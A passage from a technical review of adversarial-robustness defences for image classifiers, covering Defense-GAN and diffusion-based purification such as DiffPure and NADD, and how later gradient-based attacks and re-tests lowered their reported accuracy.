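A longer loop also rebuilds the image better, which could explain that improvement without any contribution from the gradient. In the previous table, another classifier's clean accuracy rises by about six points between the same two settings, more than the four-point gain under attack.

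Comparing these results with those for the transferred attacks suggests that the white-box attack was failing. The results below are all for classifier A and the one-step attack at ε = 0.3. Fashion-MNIST is a harder replacement for MNIST, with small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes.

| Attack and defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 99.7% | 93.4% |
| White-box, no defence | 21.7% | 10.2% |
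| White-box, Defense-GAN | 98.8% | 87.9% |
| Transferred from one substitute, Defense-GAN | 93.1% | 58.6% |
| Transferred from another substitute, Defense-GAN | 91.4% | 47.9% |

Black-box attacks did far more damage than the white-box attack, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to the large ε, since a change of 0.3 makes the clothes hard to recognise even for a person. This is a fair point, but the white-box attack used the same ε and did much less damage.

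Another warning sign was that Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on almost every image, even though its perturbations could be any size. Samangouei and colleagues ran it for only 100 steps.

### Adversarial images on the manifold itself

The strongest objection to Defense-GAN, which doesn't involve its gradients, is that a perfect search would return every generated image unchanged, since the closest generated image to G(z) is G(z) itself. An attacker can therefore use the reparameterisation attack described earlier to look for a code z whose image G(z) is close to the real image x but gets a different label.

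Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images on the generator's manifold for MNIST, so bringing an image back to that manifold does not make it safe. For this reason, they say the principle behind the defence has 0% accuracy.

The same images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect. Given an image G(z), the search starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, usually at a nearby image G(z′). The attacker had tuned the perturbation only for G(z), and the small shift to G(z′) was enough to prevent the misclassification. The search's inaccuracy protected the classifier much as a random transformation would. Athalye and colleagues then switched to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy.

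Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, later overcame this protection. They began with what they call the overpowered attack. Suppose a purifier accepts only images within a distance η of the generator's surface, and the attacker may move an image by at most ε. The purified versions of the real and the perturbed image can then be no further apart than

η + ε + η = 2η + ε

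The attack searches all pairs of codes whose images are at most this far apart for the pair whose classifier outputs differ most. It is overpowered because a real attacker could not choose the starting image or decide where the purifier's search ends. If no such pair produced different classifications, the purifier would be safe however badly its search worked. Against a basic purifier that projects the image onto the generator's surface, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

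To attack Defense-GAN on real test images, Jalal and colleagues gave up these extra powers. They fixed the image x and its label y, and looked for a single code that solves

maximise over z: E[ loss(C(G(z) + noise), y) ], with G(z) close to x

C is the classifier. The noise represents the inaccuracy of the defence's search, and the attack averages over 100 draws of it at each step, as in EOT. A solution is an image whose neighbours are also misclassified, so the exact point where the defence's search ends no longer matters much.

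Accuracy fell from 55% to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues had used (20,000 steps and 20 starts), and to 5% with the original settings (200 steps and 10 starts). The shorter search gives more varied results, so several noise levels had to be tried for each image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also describes Defense-GAN as broken by this work.

These figures depend on the perturbation budget, which looks small because both groups divide the ℓ2 length by the number of pixels. A budget of 0.0051 corresponds to a length of 0.0051 × 784, or about 4, which is roughly twice the average length that Carlini and Wagner needed on their undefended MNIST networks. Defense-GAN would probably keep more accuracy under a smaller budget. But the test is fair to Samangouei and colleagues' claims, because a one-step attack that changes every pixel by 0.3 has an ℓ2 length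 of 8.4.

Images on the manifold should also evade Defense-GAN's detector, which measures the distance to the nearest generated image. For these images that distance is zero, apart from search error. The same reasoning applies to MagNet, whose detectors Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed.

Jalal and colleagues then used the overpowered attack for adversarial training, alternating it with Mądry and colleagues' method. The resulting classifier takes the original image, without purification. On MNIST it kept 96.3% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, compared with 89.9% for Mądry and colleagues' method alone. At a budget of 2.5, the figures were 95.2% and 76.1%. Raising the budget barely lowered this classifier's accuracy, which resembles another of the warning signs, and PGD was the only attack in the comparison. The result needs a stronger test before it counts as evidence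 that generated images help.

### The limit set by the generator

Even without an attack, Defense-GAN can only be as accurate as its classifier is on generated images. This limit lowers accuracy only slightly on simple digits. Samangouei and colleagues trained one classifier on original images and another on images rebuilt by the GAN, and expected similar results because a good GAN should make the two sets nearly identical. With 200 steps and no attack, the classifier trained on originals scored 97.1% on rebuilt digits, and the one trained on rebuilt digits scored 98.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, the scores were 83.7% and 91.5%. This gap of almost eight points means that the GAN's images of clothes differ noticeably from real ones.

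The Defense-GAN paper also tested the defence on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, using images 64 pixels wide and classifiers that labelled each face as male or female. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy with Defense-GAN was between 75% and 82%, depending on the classifier, compared with about 95% on clean images with no defence. These figures are probably too high, because they come from the same kind of white-box attack that failed on MNIST. The paper did not claim robustness on CIFAR-10, so Athalye and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST.

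Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that a badly trained GAN lowers accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. This is much more likely with photographs of varied objects than with digits, because the generator has to reproduce the particular dog in a photograph, including its pose and background. If it cannot, the search returns the closest image the generator can produce, which may show a different animal.

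A weak generator also makes adversarial images harder to detect. A perturbation can increase an image's distance from the generator's surface by at most the perturbation's ℓ2 length. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits this length to 1.74. If clean images' distances vary by more than this, as they may when the generator reproduces some objects better than others, no threshold can reliably separate clean images from adversarial ones.

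MagNet, APE-GAN and PixelDefend depend less on the generator because they start from the received image and alter it. This is probably why APE-GAN could work on ImageNet, but it also makes the perturbation more likely to reach the classifier.

A better GAN would not solve the problem on its own either. A generator that can draw more kinds of detail can also draw more of the perturbation, as the longer searches on MNIST suggest, and the images it can produce would still include adversarial ones. Jalal and colleagues, whose training method also needs a good generator, found that when they used too many generated images in training, the classifier could learn to rely on the generator's flaws and end up guessing at random. Diffusion models can now rebuild complex photographs convincingly, which removes the limit on image quality, but the objection that a generator can itself produce adversarial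 images still applies.

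## Purifying images with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It can start from any noisy image, including a photograph to which the defender has just added noise, so unlike Defense-GAN, it doesn't need to search for a generated image that matches the input.

### A diffusion model as a learned denoiser

Training uses clean images. For each image x, the training program picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the image with Gaussian noise:

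x_t = √ᾱ(t) · x + √(1 − ᾱ(t)) · noise

ᾱ(t) falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1, so x_t ranges from the clean image to nearly pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and is trained to minimise the squared error between its output and the clean image. Many clean images could have produced the same x_t, and the error is lowest when the network outputs their average, weighted by how likely each one is given x_t. This average is close to a single image when there is little noise and becomes blurrier as the noise increases.

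The denoiser's output, D, also gives a direction towards more probable images, called the score:

s(x_t, t) = (√ᾱ(t) · D − x_t) / (1 − ᾱ(t))

To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and works back to t = 0 in many small steps of length h:

x_{t−h} = x_t + ½ · β(t) · h · [x_t + 2 · s(x_t, t)] + √(β(t) · h) · fresh noise

Here β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and ᾱ(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds). Each reverse step moves the image along the score and adds a little fresh noise.

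### DiffPure step by step

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed running only the last part of this process on the image that a classifier receives. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Mix the received image with noise up to a chosen time t*, using the formula for x_t.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0, in steps of 0.001.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

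The method can use an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier without retraining either. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), Blau and colleagues developed a very similar method at the same time.

Nie and colleagues justify the first step with a theorem. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising to time t, and q_t the distribution of perturbed images after the same noising. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The theorem states that

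d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

with equality only when p_t = q_t. The proof shows that the divergence changes at a rate of −½ · β(t) times the average squared difference between the two scores, which can never be positive. Clean and perturbed images therefore become steadily harder to distinguish as the noise grows.

The theorem holds for any two starting distributions, though, so noise that reduces the difference between clean and perturbed images also reduces the difference between classes, such as cats and dogs. The theorem also does not give the size of the divergence that remains at the t* a defender uses.

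A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C + γ · C_s

where δ is the perturbation, γ is half the integral of β up to t*, C depends on the number of pixel values and the probability chosen, and C_s limits the size of the score. The last two terms grow with t*, which Nie and colleagues take as a reason to keep t* small. But the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where the defence does nothing, so it limits the damage from purification without showing any benefit. It is also loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the middle term is about 27, eight times the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

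They chose t* by experiment. Clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10 they used t* = 0.1 against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and t* = 0.075 against an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet they used t* = 0.15.

### How much the noise hides

DiffPure's noise levels for CIFAR-10 follow from the schedule β(t) = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · t. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), the source of DiffPure's pre-trained CIFAR-10 model, sets β_min = 0.1 and β_max = 20. The integral of β from 0 to t* = 0.1 is ½ · 19.9 · 0.1² + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.1095. That gives ᾱ = 0.896, so DiffPure multiplies the image by 0.947 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.322.

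The model represents pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, as *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) notes. This doubles a budget of 8/255 to 0.063, and multiplying by 0.947 then reduces it to 0.059. At any single pixel, the noise is more than five times as large as the perturbation.

However, the attacker changes 3,072 values at once. If every value moves by 0.059, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.059 × √3,072, or about 3.3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.322 in every direction, so the perturbation shifts the image by 3.3 / 0.322, or about ten standard deviations, along its own direction. Someone who had both the clean and the perturbed image could tell which one the noise had been added to, with an error rate below one in a million.

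Cutting the shift to one standard deviation would require a t* of about 0.5. That would reduce the image to 28% of its contrast and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, leaving little of a 32 × 32 picture. The noise at t* = 0.1 therefore cannot hide the perturbation by itself, and any protection has to come from how the denoiser responds.

Nie and colleagues include a case simple enough to solve exactly, which they used to check their gradient calculations. They suppose that the clean data follow a bell curve with variance v. Combining their formula with the shrinkage by √ᾱ gives the share of a small change to the input that survives both noising and denoising:

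k = v · ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ + v · ᾱ)

At t* = 0.1, k is 8% for v = 0.01, 46% for v = 0.1 and 90% for v = 1. If we apply this separately to each direction in image space, the denoiser mostly removes changes in directions where clean images vary little and mostly keeps changes in directions where they vary a lot. Photographs vary a lot in overall brightness and smooth shading, but little in fine pixel-by-pixel patterns. A perturbation made for the bare classifier probably consists largely of fine patterns, so most of it should disappear. An attacker who knows about the purifier can look for a perturbation in the directions where changes survive, much as an attacker on a GAN purifier can stay on the manifold.

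### DiffPure's original results

To attack the whole system, the attacker needs the gradient through a hundred or more denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step and soon runs out of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation from the purified image back to the noisy one and uses the same amount of memory regardless of the number of steps. This gradient is exact only if the steps are infinitely small. In the Gaussian case, the error shrank steadily as the steps got smaller.

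The DiffPure paper tests its defence with both versions of AutoAttack, the standard one and the one for randomised defences, and reports the lower of the two accuracies. Counting an image as broken if either version fooled the classifier would have been a stricter test. The table compares DiffPure with the best of the paper's adversarially trained baselines that used the same kind of classifier and no extra training data.

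| Test | Classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 87.5% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.0% | 78.6% | 91.8% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 64.0% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 68.5% | 39.3% |
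| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.6% | 43.2% | 66.5% | 35.5% |

The DiffPure paper measured accuracy under attack on only 512 images, which leaves a sampling error of about two points, so its lead on ResNet-50 is slight. Its other ℓ∞ leads looked substantial in 2022, but later tests with more exact gradients gave lower accuracy.

DiffPure most clearly outperformed adversarial training on attacks that the training had not covered. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, and 4.8% under StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the same three tests. This is expected, since the purifier was trained only on clean images and so does not specialise in any particular attack.

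When the attacker was unaware of DiffPure and computed AutoAttack perturbations on the bare classifier, that classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. With DiffPure, accuracy on the same perturbed images was 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and 67.0% on ImageNet, about the same as on clean images. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, DiffPure scored 85.4% on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues took the gap between this and the 70.6% under adaptive AutoAttack as direct evidence that DiffPure does not mask its gradients. The gap does show that the gradients helped the attacker, but they could still have been inaccurate.

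DiffPure also outperformed earlier purifiers under BPDA with EOT, the only practical attack on most of the older methods. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 81.4% and the best earlier method 70%. On face photographs, with a classifier that detected eyeglasses and a perturbation budget of 16/255, DiffPure scored 90.6%. The best GAN purifier, which used a separate network to find the latent code, scored 75.0%, and one that searched for the best code, as Defense-GAN does, scored 10.8%. BPDA was evidently a weak attack on DiffPure, because AutoAttack with the adjoint gradient lowered its CIFAR-10 score by more than ten points.

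The reverse process can also run without fresh noise, following a fixed path once the forward noise has been drawn. On CIFAR-10, this version had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 90.8%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the version with fresh noise. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of randomness. Fresh noise may well help to remove the perturbation, but it may also have weakened the attack, which would produce the same difference in accuracy.

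Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use. They also say it cannot defend against changes to an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to them.

### Changing the noise and the guidance

A longer diffusion removes more of the perturbation but keeps less of the picture, and most later designs try to make this choice of t* easier. *Guided diffusion model for adversarial purification*, by Wang and colleagues (2022), allows a longer diffusion by steering the reverse process towards the received image, and *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* reports that Wu and colleagues do the same. Because the received image contains the perturbation, this steering can put it back. Other designs steer with a classifier's prediction, which goes wrong if the perturbation has already fooled that classifier. *Purify++* (2023) instead combines newer diffusion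 models with closer control of the randomness, and claimed the best result for diffusion purification on CIFAR-10.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, try to use much more noise without losing the picture. Their diffusion model adds noise without shrinking the image. Relative to an unshrunk image, DiffPure's noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.34, while NADD uses 16 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet. At 16, the perturbation in the worked example moves the image by only about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, but the noise also leaves very little of the picture.

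NADD gets the picture back from the received image. It first makes a target by adding a random offset to that image, with an ℓ2 length between 0.75 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues call this ring proximity correction, because the possible targets form a ring around the received image. They want the purified image to end up close enough to keep the object, but not so close that it recovers the perturbation. At each reverse step, NADD mixes the target with the denoiser's result. Rearranged, and leaving aside some extra noise that it adds at every step, the update is

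new image = (1 − w) · (denoiser's step) + w · target

When the noise level falls to 0.585 on CIFAR-10, or 0.78 on ImageNet, NADD drops the target and lets the denoiser finish alone.

The weight w is the ratio of the current noise level to the maximum, raised to a small power. With the published power of 0.03 for CIFAR-10, w stays near 0.9 throughout the correction. Each corrected step replaces about nine-tenths of the picture with the target, so two steps cut the noise from 16 to about 0.16. If the code follows the published formulas, the picture is therefore very close to the received image when the correction stops. It still contains the perturbation, because the random offset is shorter than a full-budget perturbation and points in an unrelated direction.

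On this reading, most of the protection comes from the last steps, where the denoiser treats the image as if its noise level were 0.585 and smooths it more heavily than DiffPure would. This fits one of the paper's experiments, in which accuracy under attack was close to zero when the correction never stopped. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the process rebuilding the perturbation. The reading fits less well with their finding that accuracy under attack improved as the starting noise rose to 16, because the starting noise should hardly matter if the correction erases it.

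Their theorem supports only the outer edge of the ring. It shows that a weight close to 1 keeps the image within the maximum distance with high probability. The guaranteed probability of staying beyond the minimum distance is only about 1/(5N), where N is the number of steps, which is below 1% for the 29 steps they use on ImageNet. This guarantee also requires the minimum distance to be smaller than 1/(5N), but they set it to 0.75.

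On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, NADD with a WideResNet-28-10 reached 90.2% clean accuracy and 71.1% under AutoAttack. Under 200 steps of PGD with EOT, it reached 59.5%, compared with 66.0% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, a gap that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. PGD with EOT was clearly the stronger attack, yet they report only AutoAttack results for ImageNet, where NADD scored 76.2% on clean images and 44.2% at 4/255. They call this a record for both purification and adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks they compare it with date from 2019 to 2021, so the claim about adversarial training is doubtful.

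### The cost of purifying an image

DiffPure is slow because every denoising step is a full pass through a large network. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, Nie and colleagues measured 0.055 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image without a defence and 10.56 seconds with t* = 0.1, about 190 times as long. On ImageNet with t* = 0.15, the time rose from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds. The time grows in proportion to t*, which sets how much noise is added.

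Nguyen and colleagues timed several purifiers on ImageNet with a newer processor, the H100. Lee and Kim's method adds noise in increments over several successive purification runs.

| Purifier | Runs | Denoising steps | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 100 | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim | 8 | 620 | 46.98 |
| Lee and Kim | 1 | 200 | 15.88 |
| NADD | 1 | 29 | 1.08 |

NADD is about four times as fast as DiffPure, and nearly all of that gain comes from taking fewer steps, since the two take about the same time per step. The 47-fold speed-up that Nguyen and colleagues claim is relative to the eight-run method, and the table gives a ratio of about 43. The paper's appendix lists longer times, including 2.5 seconds for an ImageNet image at a setting of 20, which is hard to reconcile with 1.08 seconds for 29 steps. Even at one second per image, purification takes far longer than classification.

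Testing the defence takes much more compute than running it. An attack that averages 20 gradients through 100 denoising steps needs 2,000 passes through the diffusion model for each update to the image, plus the backward computation, and AutoAttack makes hundreds of updates. This is why Nie and colleagues attacked only 512 images, as did Nguyen and colleagues. A purifier with fewer steps takes less compute both to run and to attack. Because NADD's reverse process is short, its evaluation could backpropagate through every step without the adjoint method's approximation.

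## How well diffusion purification survives attackers who know it

DiffPure's 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was measured against an attack that used approximate gradients. Later attacks with better gradients reduced it to below 50% at the same perturbation budget of 8/255.

### Why these purifiers are hard to attack

To run PGD on the whole system, an attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image that enters the purifier. If x_t is the image with t denoising steps still to go, the chain rule gives this gradient one step at a time:

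∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t

The last factor depends on the signals inside the diffusion network during that step, so ordinary backpropagation would have to keep the signals from all of DiffPure's 100 or more steps in memory at once.

The other difficulty is that DiffPure adds random noise, so the same image comes out differently each time. The attacker therefore has to average gradients over many runs, and a single misclassification may only reflect an unlucky draw. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, argue that both problems have distorted earlier tests. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also mentions concerns that the randomness masks gradients.

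### Adjoint, surrogate and exact gradients

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, whose gradient accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) measured how this affects the evaluation of SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion and is small enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under AutoAttack, accuracy with SODEF was 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 49.3% when it used full ones. The classifier scored 53.7% without SODEF, so the adjoint method made SODEF appear to help when it actually lowered accuracy.

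Lee and Kim instead use a surrogate gradient. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so the attacker builds a copy of the purifier that takes only a few steps, backpropagates through it, and tries the resulting image on the real purifier. The copy's exact gradient only approximates that of the real defence, but unlike BPDA with the identity function, it accounts for what the denoiser does to the image.

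Checkpointing makes the exact gradient practical to compute by reducing the memory it needs. The attack first runs the purifier forwards and saves only the image that enters each step and the noise drawn there. It then goes through the steps in reverse order. For each one, it reloads the saved image, repeats the step with the same noise, multiplies the gradient by that step's factor, and discards the network's internal signals, so these occupy memory for only one step at a time. For a CIFAR-10 image, 100 saved images and 100 sets of noise come to 614,400 numbers, or about 2.5 megabytes. The drawback is that every step runs forwards twice.

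The repeated step has to reuse the saved noise, because fresh noise would make it part of a different run of the purifier and give the wrong gradient for the run that the attack differentiates.

### Re-tests of DiffPure from 2023 to 2026

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 using PGD with EOT. Its accuracy was 74.4% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.8% when it used surrogate gradients, so the choice of gradient alone changed the result by more than 27 points. In related experiments on configuring a purifier, they ran 200 PGD steps and averaged 20 random draws at each.

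They also found that AutoAttack was a poor choice for testing these defences. With surrogate gradients, it left DiffPure with 63.6% robust accuracy, almost 17 points higher than PGD with EOT did. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the two attacks were much closer, leaving 81.7% under AutoAttack and 79.5% under PGD with EOT.

BPDA was an even weaker attack. The table compares it with the best attack that differentiated through the defence or a surrogate for it. ADP moves the image towards more probable images in small noisy steps. The guided purifier, the 2022 design, steers the reverse process towards the received image. DISCO rebuilds the image without a diffusion model.

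| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under full or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| Guided purifier | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The guided purifier lost more than 50 points, which fits the concern that steering towards the received image restores the perturbation. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT instead of AutoAttack, using full backpropagation if memory allows and a surrogate otherwise.

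Kang, Song and Li's DiffAttack, also from 2023, saves memory by backpropagating through the chain one segment at a time. It also adds a loss term that targets the partly denoised images. Its published result for DiffPure was 46.9%, close to Lee and Kim's.

*ADBM* (2024) reports a test of DiffPure against PGD with checkpointing and many random draws. With 100 reverse steps, accuracy under attack was 45.8% with DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, and 41.2% with DDIM, which normally adds none. With 10 steps, accuracy was 41.0% with both.

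This helps explain why removing the fresh noise cut accuracy by about 31 points in Nie and colleagues' tests. With better gradients the gap is less than five points, so most of the noise's apparent benefit probably came from interfering with the attack.

Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure in 2026 with Auto-PGD, using exact gradients computed with checkpointing and 20 draws per step, and reduced its accuracy to 45.7%. When they re-ran DiffAttack, it was weaker than originally reported.

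| Who ran the attack | Attack | Gradient | DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Adjoint | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Surrogate | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues | DiffAttack | Segment by segment | 55.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Auto-PGD with EOT | Exact | 45.7% |

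Exact gradients lowered accuracy by only about one point more than Lee and Kim's surrogate had. The big improvement in the attack came from abandoning the adjoint method. The similar results from two quite different ways of computing the gradient suggest that better gradients alone won't lower accuracy much further, although a different kind of attack still could.

DiffPure's accuracy under attack, about 46%, is almost 20 points below the AutoAttack score of the adversarially trained network that it appeared to beat in 2022. It is roughly the same as that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, though DiffPure's clean accuracy is a little higher.

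Du and colleagues also tested a purifier built on an energy-based model, a network that gives probable images low scores. The purifier cleans an image by moving it towards lower scores in small, noisy steps. Accuracy under attack was 7.8%. They argue that earlier tests overstated the robustness of such purifiers by relying on BPDA or shortened sampling.

### One purified copy or many

With a random purifier, the same image can get different labels on different runs, so a tester has to choose how to measure accuracy. The simplest rule is to purify the image once and check the label. The defender can also purify it many times and take a majority vote or average the classifier's scores.

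If an attack leaves an image with a 60% chance of getting the correct label on each purified copy, and the same wrong label otherwise, a majority vote over 11 copies is right about 75% of the time, and a vote over 51 copies about 93%. If the attack lowers the chance to 40%, the same votes are right only about 25% and 7% of the time. Voting therefore helps the defender on images where the correct label is still the more likely one, and hurts on the rest.

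Du and colleagues' results show both effects. They averaged the outputs from 50 purified copies, which works much like a vote.

| Test on DiffPure | One copy | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.0% | 93.3% |
| DiffAttack, re-run | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Auto-PGD with EOT and exact gradients | 45.7% | 42.8% |

Averaging more copies made the weaker attack appear less effective and the stronger one more effective. It also raised clean accuracy, so the drop caused by the stronger attack grew from 43 points to more than 50. A defender can't count on this kind of voting to recover the accuracy DiffPure lost.

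A third rule counts an image as broken if the classifier ever mislabels it during the attack. If the classifier has a 90% chance of labelling an image correctly on each run, the image has only a 35% chance of surviving ten runs, even if the attack makes no progress. Du and colleagues warn that stopping at the first wrong answer can overstate an attack's strength. This may explain part of the gap between the published accuracy of 46.9% under DiffAttack and the higher accuracy in their re-run.

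*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the scoring rule. The paper reports an attack at 8/255 on a nine-step version of Lee and Kim's own purifier, using 64 ImageNet pictures that the system had classified correctly. Over the second half of the 100-step attack, accuracy averaged 28.1% and fell as low as 21.9%. Only 14.1% of the pictures were labelled correctly at every step. Since the purifier's clean accuracy was 70.7%, the 28.1% average corresponds to about 20% when pictures it misclassified before the attack are included.

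The right rule depends on how people will use the system. If an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly and needs only one mistake, the strictest rule is fair. If the defender votes over many copies, a tester should do the same, as Kassis, Hengartner and Yu did in *DiffBreak* (2025). But voting multiplies the defender's computation. At DiffPure's 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture on an H100, 50 copies would take almost three and a half minutes if run one after another.

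### What the purifier does to the image

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that purifiers seldom restore the original picture. They purified a picture several times and averaged the results, then added random noise of 16/255 to the picture and purified it again. They repeated this with different noise to see how each colour value in the output responded.

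The purifiers' output stayed the same regardless of the noise at relatively few positions. At many more, it shifted in the same direction whether the noise had raised or lowered the input, because the purifiers were smoothing the picture towards something new. At the remaining positions, the output still depended on the noise, and an attacker can exploit those positions. The test used random noise, so it gives only indirect evidence of what happens to an adversarial perturbation.

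Wang and colleagues also explain why BPDA's identity shortcut works badly against diffusion purifiers. The shortcut is reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, which leave a clean picture nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean pictures.

In the Gaussian example from the DiffPure paper, about 8% of a change survived in one direction and 90% in another. Suppose the bare classifier has a weight of 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The true weights of the whole system are then 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. BPDA uses 4 and 1, so it puts most of an ℓ2 budget into the first direction, where the denoiser removes about 92% of the change. Its perturbation moves the score only 55% as far as one of the same length that follows the true weights.

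Räber and colleagues tried a more careful form of BPDA. They trained a separate network to imitate Lee and Kim's purifier and used that network's gradients for the attack. The attack did not reduce accuracy, which was 69% on 100 images at 8/255, compared with 68% without an attack. They suspect it failed because the imitation could not capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours.

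### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

A surrogate doesn't have to imitate one particular purifier. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through a three-step diffusion purifier, averaging over 5 draws at each of 40 PGD steps, then tested them on other purifiers. The attacker knew the classifier, a ResNet-50, but had no access to the gradients or outputs of the purifier under attack. The test used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 500 photographs from an ImageNet-style dataset.

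Two of the targets were 2025 designs. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise where a network's attention is concentrated, and SSNI estimates how much noise each image needs. The table shows how often each attack produced a wrong label.

| Attack | DiffPure | DC | SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the bare classifier | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| BPDA with EOT | 15.8% | 22.6% | 64.0% |
| DiffBreak | 53.0% | 56.4% | 63.4% |
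| DiffAttack | 60.0% | 65.6% | 87.0% |
| PGD with EOT through the three-step purifier | 63.6% | 69.6% | 91.2% |

An attacker unaware of the purifier achieves almost nothing, since the purifiers mislabel 2% to 5% of these pictures even without an attack. The simple surrogate attack leaves DC with about 30% accuracy and SSNI with about 9%. A direct attack on either purifier should do at least as well. DiffBreak's figures are not a fair test of its full strength, because it is designed to limit the change in the image as measured by LPIPS, a perceptual model, instead of using an ℓ∞ budget. Wang and colleagues matched the two attacks on LPIPS.

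These results also weaken the case for picking a purifier at random for each image. If one perturbation gets past most of the purifiers, hiding the choice gives little protection.

DC and SSNI are newer than DiffPure, but Nguyen and colleagues' NADD has higher reported robustness than either, at 59.5% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT. Nobody seems to have published an independent attack on it. If its early, very noisy steps contribute as little as its formulas suggest, an attacker could try skipping them and differentiating only through the final denoising. Shorter surrogates of this kind have worked against other defences with many steps.

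### Realistic compression: robustness or cost?

Räber and colleagues mainly test purifiers that take little compute to attack. These are learned compression networks, which turn a picture into a short code and rebuild it from the code. Some of them invent plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what the code left out. Räber and colleagues call this quality "realism" and define it by how closely the distribution of rebuilt pictures matches that of natural ones.

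The CRDR network has a setting that controls realism, which allowed a comparison of low and high realism in the same network. CRDR is deterministic and gives exact gradients, so an attacker needs neither EOT nor a surrogate. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 behind CRDR, measured on 5,000 images.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
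| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
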